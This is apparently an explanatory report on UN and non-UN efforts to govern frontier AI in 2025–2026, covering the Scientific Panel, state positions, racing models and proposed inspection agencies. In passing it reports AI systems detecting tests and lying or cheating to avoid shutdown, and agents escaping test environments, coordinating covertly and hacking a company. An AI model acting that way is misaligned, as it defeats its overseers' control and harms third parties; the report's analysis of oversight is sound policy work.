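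In October 2023 Guterres appointed 39 advisers, who recommended both bodies in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) recounts that the advisers found hundreds of guides and sets of principles for AI but no comprehensive global framework for putting them into practice. They also counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Besides the scientific panel and a policy dialogue twice a year, they recommended a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the Secretariat, but they did not propose an agency with powers of its own.

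The annex, called the Global Digital Compact, followed within days. Much of it concerns other matters, such as internet access and data protection. Governments then spent most of 2025 negotiating the rules for the two AI bodies, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the talks. The June draft added an explicit statement that it covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote, so the United States did not formally oppose it then. A month later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

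### The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for both bodies. The Panel has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General picks through an open call and the Assembly appoints for three years. They serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, must disclose conflicts of interest and cannot be UN employees. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China, Germany and the United States each have two members. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

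The Panel summarises existing research and does no experiments itself. It publishes a yearly report, and shorter briefs when it sees a need. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel may tell governments that current tests cannot show whether an AI system is safe, but not that they should ban the system until better tests exist.

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that people often call the Panel an "IPCC for AI". Governments approve the summary of each report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The AI Panel's members control their own text and finished their first report about three months after they first met, but any government that dislikes the report can point out that it never approved it.

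The resolution sets no budget. It asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", which the cash crisis has made scarce. It also encourages voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Chatham House reported concern that the UN's digital technology office, which runs the Panel's secretariat, would come to depend on donations from technology companies. The first report's donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and included no technology companies.

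Excluding military AI may have made the resolution easier to pass, but the limit is awkward because the same system can repair a hospital's software or look for weaknesses in an enemy's. The Panel has also applied the limit to biology and chemistry, where it excludes malicious uses that concern the military.

### The vote in February 2026

The appointments to the panel would normally have been a formality, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies all voted in favour, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

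The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia abstained, but the UN's account of the meeting doesn't include their reasons. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one expert on the list, nominated by Russia, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

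The United States objected before the Panel had published anything, so it was objecting to the UN's role and not to any finding. It could not stop the appointments, but the majority that created the Panel could not require the United States or its companies to give the Panel information.

### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report at the start of July. The Panel mainly argues that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Top scores on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. One study found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. These figures will soon be out of date, so the Panel has good reason to publish briefs between its annual reports.

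Testing has become harder, partly because developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some systems can also detect when they are being tested, and researchers have caught systems lying and cheating to avoid being shut down. The Panel is particularly concerned about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It says there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating.

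The report also describes who has the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages badly. In one study, machine translation involving Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

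The Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions on several important questions. It does not know whether AI's effect on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies. The evidence on jobs is mixed. American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI have lost ground, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The Panel also does not know how much AI increases the risk that a terrorist group could start a pandemic, or which of more than 40 types of rule and guideline for AI work. Governments therefore face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have good evidence it may be too late to act on it.

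The Panel is barred from prescribing policy and mostly complies, but in places it comes close to prescribing it. It says that without rigorous independent testing, like that for medicines and aircraft, safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, which clearly implies that AI should be tested this way. It also starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale. That is a political judgement rather than a scientific finding, and the United States disputes it.

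Bengio led a similar assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UN Panel covers more topics, including jobs, culture and children, and can claim a mandate from the whole Assembly. A fuller version of the panel's report will follow in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

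### The first Global Dialogue

Every government can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, though the advisers had wanted two meetings a year. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary in their own names, so governments don't negotiate the text or promise to follow it.

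About 4,000 delegates came to the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because UNESCO's members unanimously adopted a text on AI ethics in 2021. He presumably meant that these countries had not taken part in the summits and groups where richer countries discussed AI among themselves.

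The Geneva meeting therefore let many governments state their views, but it set no rules, and the Dialogue's terms did not require it to. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres used the meeting to announce a child safety pledge, a network and a fund to help poorer countries use AI, and a project on AI's environmental effects. These were the Secretary-General's initiatives, and the fund will do little until it receives contributions.

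The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028 and points out that governments could use it to start work on a treaty. They could also decide that the two bodies have failed and close them.

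### From voluntary pauses to Bridgetown

By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for slower AI development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). On 16 September, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

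He was right about the difficulty, which companies face just as the two racing states did in the earlier model. But neither of the UN's AI bodies can check whether anyone has paused. The Dialogue is a meeting, and the Panel reads published research and has no right to enter data centres.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In his last address to the Assembly, Guterres asked the leading countries to share information about safety risks, cooperate on testing and prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI" (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026).

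The next day, 23 September, France brought frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to the Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Bengio spoke, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel had just published a brief describing how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. France argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which would make it a matter for the Council. The Council can discuss military uses, but three of the states most likely to object to binding limits on AI have vetoes there.

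On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 participants from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. It issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Call urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips and urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister had called for such control, and Finland's minister said the summit had heeded their call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

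Although the summit was about safety, the Call mainly asks for money and access rather than limits on the companies building the most dangerous systems. Money and access would help with safety, because a country must be able to test an AI system to protect its people from it, but better-equipped regulators in Barbados would not slow down a laboratory in California or Beijing.

Guterres went further and called on governments to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that lack the means to apply it. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he also described the request as a call to "begin discussions", which is much easier than developing a framework.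 He told the summit that there was no single model for managing AI's risks, and he did not ask for one set of rules for everyone.

He repeated the request the next day in a Security Council debate on conflict and new technology. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, and said the most capable countries had the greatest responsibility. He also wanted human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Both subjects are outside the remit of the Panel and the Dialogue.

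### What governments want

Governments' own statements in 2026 show five broad positions.

| | Who should make the rules | What they want from the UN |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National governments | Dialogue at most, and a return to its "core missions" |
| China | All countries, with the UN as the "main channel" | Help for developing countries, and no technological barriers |
| Russia | Each state for itself | Talks between governments, by consensus |
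| European governments | Governments together, within the UN | An independent Panel, safeguards and oversight |
| Developing countries | International frameworks that they help to write | Money, computing power and a say |

Kratsios told the Council in September that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said rapid progress was no reason to pause. The administration is still willing to discuss some risks, but on terms the rest of the UN cannot change. It has accepted voluntary safety commitments from American companies and made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

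China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the November debate that governments should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers" (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). He did not name the United States, but American limits on exports of advanced chips are the obvious target. In February China had asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Russia's deputy ambassador said in September that human control of AI came first, but that each state should decide on its own controls, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Russia also insists on consensus, which would let any one government block a common rule.

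At the same meeting, France's foreign minister called for rules within the UN and a global mechanism to govern AI. Britain's foreign minister stressed safety, transparency from companies and preparation for accidents. In the February debate, the European Union and Britain had said the Panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence, and Britain had asked the Panel to publish its working methods.

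Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, wanted frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI. Oweke explains that many of these governments feel trapped by tax and debt rules that richer states wrote, and hope to avoid the same dependence in AI. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more specific in Bridgetown. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She said this had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados is a small market, but a group of countries insisting on the same condition could have some influence over companies that want to sell to them.

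These positions fit the distribution of computing power fairly well. The United States has the most to lose from a limit on frontier AI. China is second and wants access to foreign chips. Most European and developing countries have little frontier AI to restrain, so they would give up less by supporting rules. The statements are therefore weak evidence about values, though they may still be sincere, since people can hold a principle that also suits them. China's support for the UN is also largely untested, because nobody has yet asked it to accept a UN limit on its own laboratories.

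### What agreed facts could change

The Panel could contribute most directly by persuading governments that disagree about the danger. A version of the earlier model of two racing states shows when this would be enough. As before, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 6, and the other gets 0. Now suppose each racing state adds some risk of a disaster that would lower each state's payoff by 30. If each adds a 5% risk, each state's payoff falls by 1.5 on average when one races and by 3 when both do. The numbers are again invented, and the table gives one state's payoff.

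| Risk added by each racing state | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 5.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | −6 | −11 |

Whatever the other does, each government does better by racing if both believe the risk is 1%, and by holding back if both believe it is 20%. In the second case, both would hold back without inspectors or penalties. A scientific panel would therefore solve the problem if it correctly persuaded both governments that the risk is 20% rather than 1%.

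At a 5% risk, the two governments can agree on the facts and still disagree about which of them should hold back. If one state is racing, the other does better by holding back (−1.5) than by joining in (−2). But each would rather be the only one racing, which yields 4.5. Each may therefore try to make the other give way, perhaps by racing early and refusing to stop. The same conflict arises for any risk between about 3% and 10%. An assessment of the risk does not determine which of them should make the sacrifice, or what the other should offer in return.

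The Panel is also a long way from giving governments a probability of an AI catastrophe. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but scientists disagree widely about how likely this is. A report that 40 people must broadly accept is likely to be cautious. Further research might also lower estimates of the risk, which would give governments less reason to hold back.

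Older environmental treaties suggest that the cost of acting matters a great deal. Scientific assessments helped governments agree in 1987 to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and then to tighten the limits several times. But the substitutes were also fairly cheap, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. The IPCC's work on climate change has been at least as thorough, but global emissions rose by more than half between its first report in 1990 and the early 2020s. Replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive, and governments never settled who should pay. Slowing frontier AI looks closer to the climate case, and the leading states also fear losing a military and economic advantage to each other.

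Facts may not even narrow the disagreement over access to AI. Few governments would dispute that the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. American officials can take this as a lead to protect, while China can take it as a reason to remove trade barriers and Barbados as a reason to share chips. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks is "already in our hands". If so, more reports would do little to remove the main obstacle.

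The Panel can do more where no powerful state has to give anything up. In a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit, it recommended no binding measures but pointed to the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, in which the systems are often less safe. A health ministry in Ethiopia could do this for Tigrinya without American or Chinese permission. Guterres also wants common reporting of accidents and near misses, which would require somewhat more of the leading companies, but much less than a pause would. Testing and reporting could both make AI safer for many people without changing the competition to build the most advanced systems.

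The wider framework will be harder to deliver by Guterres's deadline of November 2027, and the task will fall to his successor.

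## Proposals for an international AI agency, and agreements made outside the UN

Guterres's framework would depend on governments sharing tests and information, and it would have no power to stop a dangerous project. Researchers have proposed stronger bodies that could inspect data centres, withhold computer chips or build AI systems themselves, but none of these bodies exists. In the autumn of 2026, the governments and companies closest to the technology made three arrangements outside the UN.

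### What the proposed bodies would do

| Proposal | What it would inspect | What it would license or certify | What it would build | What it would forbid or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | AI companies and data centres | Compliance with common standards | Help for countries that lack AI | Nothing on its own authority |
| Treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Makers, sellers and owners of advanced chips | Countries that may import them | Nothing | Advanced chips for all other countries |
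| Audits modelled on civil aviation | Governments' own regulators | Countries that regulate AI properly | Nothing | Trade with uncertified countries, if other states agree |
| Joint research laboratory | Nothing | Nothing | Shared research or AI systems | Nothing |
| Allied public–private partnership | Its own sites | Nothing | The largest AI systems | Nothing directly |
| UN-centred platform | High-risk AI systems | Common standards | Shared testing tools | Risky experiments and releases in an emergency |

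*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines several of these proposals, describing four institutions that would reinforce each other. National regulation would come first. A company would have to notify its government before using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Later, it might also need permission to start training and separate permission to release the model. An International AI Agency would then make national rules consistent, check that states applied them and help to spread the benefits of AI. Its monitoring could begin by comparing companies' published promises with their conduct. Remote checks on chips and visits to data centres would come later.

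Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would penalise refusal by not selling the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. Belfield estimates the rule would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. A handful of countries dominate the supply chain, and chips improve so quickly that a stockpile would soon be outdated. Governments would keep a register of who owned each chip. They could also require a feature that reveals a chip's rough location by timing its reply to a coded signal, or one that stops the chip working without regular approval.

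Random checks could be very effective at a declared site. If the owner had tampered with 1% of the chips in a large data centre, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. The chance is about the same whether the site holds 30,000 chips or 3 million. But these checks would give inspectors no information about undeclared data centres.

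Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and Western companies would build the largest AI systems together, much as several of them shared the cost of the F-35 fighter. Belfield compares this project with a purely private one and a purely national one on seven qualities, and ranks it first on five, including safety, legitimacy and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the one for peacefulness is doubtful, since China might find an American-led alliance as threatening as the United States alone.

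Other researchers want a joint laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre, where scientists from rival countries work together. Belfield objects that frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics and considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. A laboratory limited to safety research might be easier to accept, but it would not remove the problem entirely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. The study found that sharing complex safety technology took a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

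In 2023 a group led by the political scientist Robert Trager proposed the aviation model, under which an international body would audit governments rather than companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization already checks whether countries supervise their airlines properly. In 2015 it announced serious faults in Thailand's supervision. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. The organisation had imposed no penalty, but its finding mattered because other countries controlled access to their airports. An AI version would similarly depend on countries with large markets or advanced chips being willing to deny access to countries that failed an audit.

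The most ambitious plan for the UN itself is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and most contributors came from Chinese institutes and companies, though one of the two leaders was a Cambridge researcher. The paper proposes a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, power to set standards and some authority to oversee how states carry them out. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend risky experiments, halt the release of AI systems or freeze funds. The plan does not explain who would order these measures or how they would vote. It accepts that states' duties would have to come from treaties, because the Assembly cannot bind states. Those treaties would affect most frontier AI only if China and the United States ratified them.

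### How nuclear enforcement works, and where it would stop

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, can detect a violation but has little power to punish one. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material and give the agency the designs of its nuclear plants. Inspectors then measure the material and check it against the state's records. They try to detect whether enough is missing to make a bomb, an amount the agency puts at about 8 kg for plutonium.

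If the figures don't add up or the state refuses access, the agency's director general reports to its 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in breach by a simple majority, and nobody has a veto. It can then cut off technical help and recommend suspending the state's rights as a member. Suspension requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, which includes all the agency's members. The Board can also report the case to the Security Council, which can order sanctions, but any permanent member of the Council can block them.

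The Board has found six countries in breach: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had already decided to cooperate. The Board reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when the country tested a bomb. In 2011 the Board voted by 17 to 6 to report Syria over a suspected secret reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed any further step, and the Council did nothing.

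Suppose an AI agency worked the same way and a company in California secretly trained a model above an agreed limit. The American government would have had to declare the company's data centres, so inspectors could compare the declared use of the chips with records of their activity. If they found a discrepancy, the Board could declare the United States in breach, even if the American governor voted against it. The case would then go to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any penalty. China could do the same for a company in Beijing. If the company were in Brazil, the Council could impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoed them.

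In the earlier model of two racing states, a state that cheated faced an expected fine of pf, where p is the chance of detection and f is the size of the penalty. If v is the chance of a veto, the expected fine falls to pf(1 − v). For the United States and China, v is close to 1, so the expected fine from the Council is close to zero however good the inspectors are. A public finding could still hurt the company, since customers might leave and foreign governments might ban its products, but other countries would have to impose these consequences themselves.

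The nuclear model also places much lighter obligations on the United States and China than on other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, the same five that hold vetoes in the UN Security Council. They admit inspectors only to civilian sites they choose to offer, and the United States can exclude any site on national security grounds. An AI agency that copied these terms exactly could require inspections in almost every country, but not in the United States or China, which together have about nine tenths of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

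### The Iran rule that no veto could block

The Security Council once found a way to stop a veto from protecting a country that broke an agreement. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which lifted the sanctions in six earlier resolutions but allowed them to return if Iran broke the deal, even if a permanent member objected. Diplomats called this provision "snapback".

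Any state in the deal could complain to the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the old sanctions would return automatically. The nine votes and absence of a veto normally needed to impose sanctions were therefore needed to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could restore them by vetoing the resolution, and Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran.

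The United States was the first to try to use the rule, in August 2020. It had left the deal two years earlier but argued that it still counted as a participant because Resolution 2231 named it as one. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and almost every government ignored its announcement that the sanctions had returned.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a stronger case in 2025. Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019 and had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, although the deal capped enrichment at 3.67%. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites soon afterwards, and Iran restricted inspections. The three European governments triggered snapback on 28 August but offered to delay the return of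 UN sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks.

On 19 September four members of the Council (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same count a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Russia and China argued that the European complaint was invalid because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They treated Resolution 2231 as having expired on 18 October 2025, when the Council had originally planned to end its consideration of the issue. The European Union restored its own sanctions, but Russia and China did not accept that they had to follow the UN sanctions. Snapback restored only the old obligations. The Council still had to agree on who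 would supervise them, so Russia and China could veto the experts' mandate a year later.

The penalty did not improve inspection either. Iran had agreed on new arrangements with the IAEA on 9 September, but after the sanctions returned, it said the arrangements no longer applied. Iran might have obstructed inspectors anyway after the bombing, but an automatic penalty can end cooperation when inspectors most need it.

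### Would states accept such a rule for AI?

Russia and China could accept snapback in 2015 because it threatened Iran rather than them, was due to expire after ten years, and would restore sanctions they had already voted for. An AI version covering every country would let China start a process that penalised American companies, with no American veto over the result, and would let the United States do the same to Chinese companies. Neither government has shown any sign of wanting this, and after 2025 Russia and China will probably be more careful about giving up a veto even over another country's case.

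A rule that exempted the permanent members would be easier for them to accept, but it would miss most frontier AI, and other countries would have good reason to complain of a double standard. States would have to agree in advance on who could trigger penalties and, because there are no earlier AI sanctions to restore, on what those penalties would be. Requiring complaints from several states, or a finding by an independent board, would reduce the danger of a malicious complaint but make the rule slower to apply.

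Snapback is useful because the penalty takes effect unless somebody acts to prevent it, and such a mechanism does not require the Security Council. Under Belfield's chip agreement, a country would lose access to new chips if its certificate lapsed, so there would be nothing to veto. But the United States controls much of the supply chain and is unlikely to cut itself off, while China is already subject to American export controls and is trying to make its own chips. The plan would have most influence over countries such as Saudi Arabia that import advanced chips in large numbers.

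### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Chips do not emit detectable radiation as uranium and plutonium do, but a large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. Belfield calculates that by 2030 the largest training run could use 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain for advanced chips is also easier to monitor in some ways than the nuclear one. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

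The nuclear comparison is much weaker once training is over. A finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy and its owner can publish, and nobody can recover every copy afterwards. Hatz finds no direct nuclear parallel for this. Controls on chips would also miss dangerous systems if developers learned to build them with much less computing power. Belfield admits that this would make the case for all four institutions far weaker.

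Private ownership of AI is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that governments ran the bomb programmes in 1946, while a few companies now decide what AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. But states have great power over companies through markets, infrastructure and law, and inspectors already visit hundreds of private chemical factories each year. The harder problem is that a government may not want to use this power against companies it regards as a national asset.

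Civilian uses make an AI agreement harder to verify than a nuclear one. An enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, but inspectors can measure how far it has enriched the uranium. An AI model that helps a hospital find faults in its software can also help a spy exploit them, and no measurement of the model can distinguish the two uses. Hatz describes research on an American and Soviet missile treaty which concluded that AI treaties, too, need visible differences between what they permit and what they forbid. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a ban on harmful uses, but it would also restrict many harmless uses.

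Nuclear institutions developed slowly. The IAEA had no model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency opened. By contrast, even at the slower rate in the UN panel's report, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about 17 times in ten years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but an AI agency would have to update its rules much faster than the IAEA did.

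Critics also say that Hiroshima gave governments a shared understanding of the danger of nuclear weapons, and that they have no such understanding of AI. Belfield replies that the leading states largely agree that frontier AI could threaten their security, and that tests of new models will provide more evidence. Both sides may exaggerate how much a shared understanding of the danger helped to control nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 even though everyone knew about Hiroshima. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. By analogy, the United States and China might agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and smaller states well before they agree to limit themselves.

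### Three arrangements made outside the UN in 2026

On 29 September President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's new name for AI). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding regulation.

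Also that month, after a summit, the American government announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The third arrangement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November.

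| | White House Accord | US–China talks | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, with the US government | The two governments | Nine states and nine companies by 10 November |
| Duties | Internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight | To talk, and to communicate about incidents | Common tests, disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts |
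| Deadlines | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | None announced | None |
| Means of checking | Auditors whom the companies hire | None announced | Independent evaluation "where appropriate", and national authorities |

The White House Accord has the clearest timetable, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). But the companies hire their own auditors, who may not want to lose a rich client, and the hiring is due a month before the minimum standards are ready. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).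 The promises would be more credible if the board could read the audits and publish them.

The US–China talks bring together the two governments that matter most, but they have produced little that anyone could check. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

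The incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control attacked a Chinese power grid, American officials could quickly tell China that nobody had ordered the attack. China would have to decide whether to believe them, but a misunderstanding would be less likely to become a war. Both governments would benefit, and neither would have to slow down its companies.

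The Paris Call contains the most detailed promises. In the text published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to build ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Signatories will publish test results in a standard format unless the results are sensitive, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The declaration lists verification among the subjects that urgently need results, but it creates no inspectors. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no common limits on risk.

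The United States did not sign the Paris Call, though Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either. Only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to both the Paris Call and the White House Accord, and no Chinese company has joined either. A Chinese developer that made a serious mistake in training would therefore have broken no promise under any of the three arrangements, while an American developer would have broken only voluntary ones.

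### Can small groups act sooner, and should they?

Small groups can reach agreement quickly. In July 1963, after years of wider talks had produced no treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries later joined. A similar approach could work for AI because few countries and companies work at the frontier. Belfield thinks that rules could focus on five to ten of the largest companies, and an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover most of them.

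The test ban also shows the risk of important countries staying out, since France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Compliance was at least easy to check, because other countries could detect the explosions from a distance. Nobody can detect from abroad whether a company has skipped a safety test, so an AI agreement needs much more cooperation from its members.

Excluded countries object partly on grounds of fairness. Chesterman notes that only the seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all the AI initiatives that the UN's advisers counted in 2024. People elsewhere face many of the same dangers but have no say in the rules. The World Internet Conference complains of "small cliques" and says that exclusive rules weaken wider cooperation. Its contributors include Chinese companies that would gain from an end to American chip controls, but countries other than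 China can also see that a rule presented as a safety measure may protect the lead of the countries that wrote it.

Exclusion can also make an agreement less effective. Hatz describes a warning from nuclear history that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Countries that feel cheated have more reason to smuggle chips or offer developers weaker rules. The effect depends on who is missing. An agreement without Barbados could still make frontier AI much safer, although Barbadians might reasonably resent it. If China or the United States were missing, one of the two main competitors would be free to race, and the agreement's members would soon face pressure to do the same.

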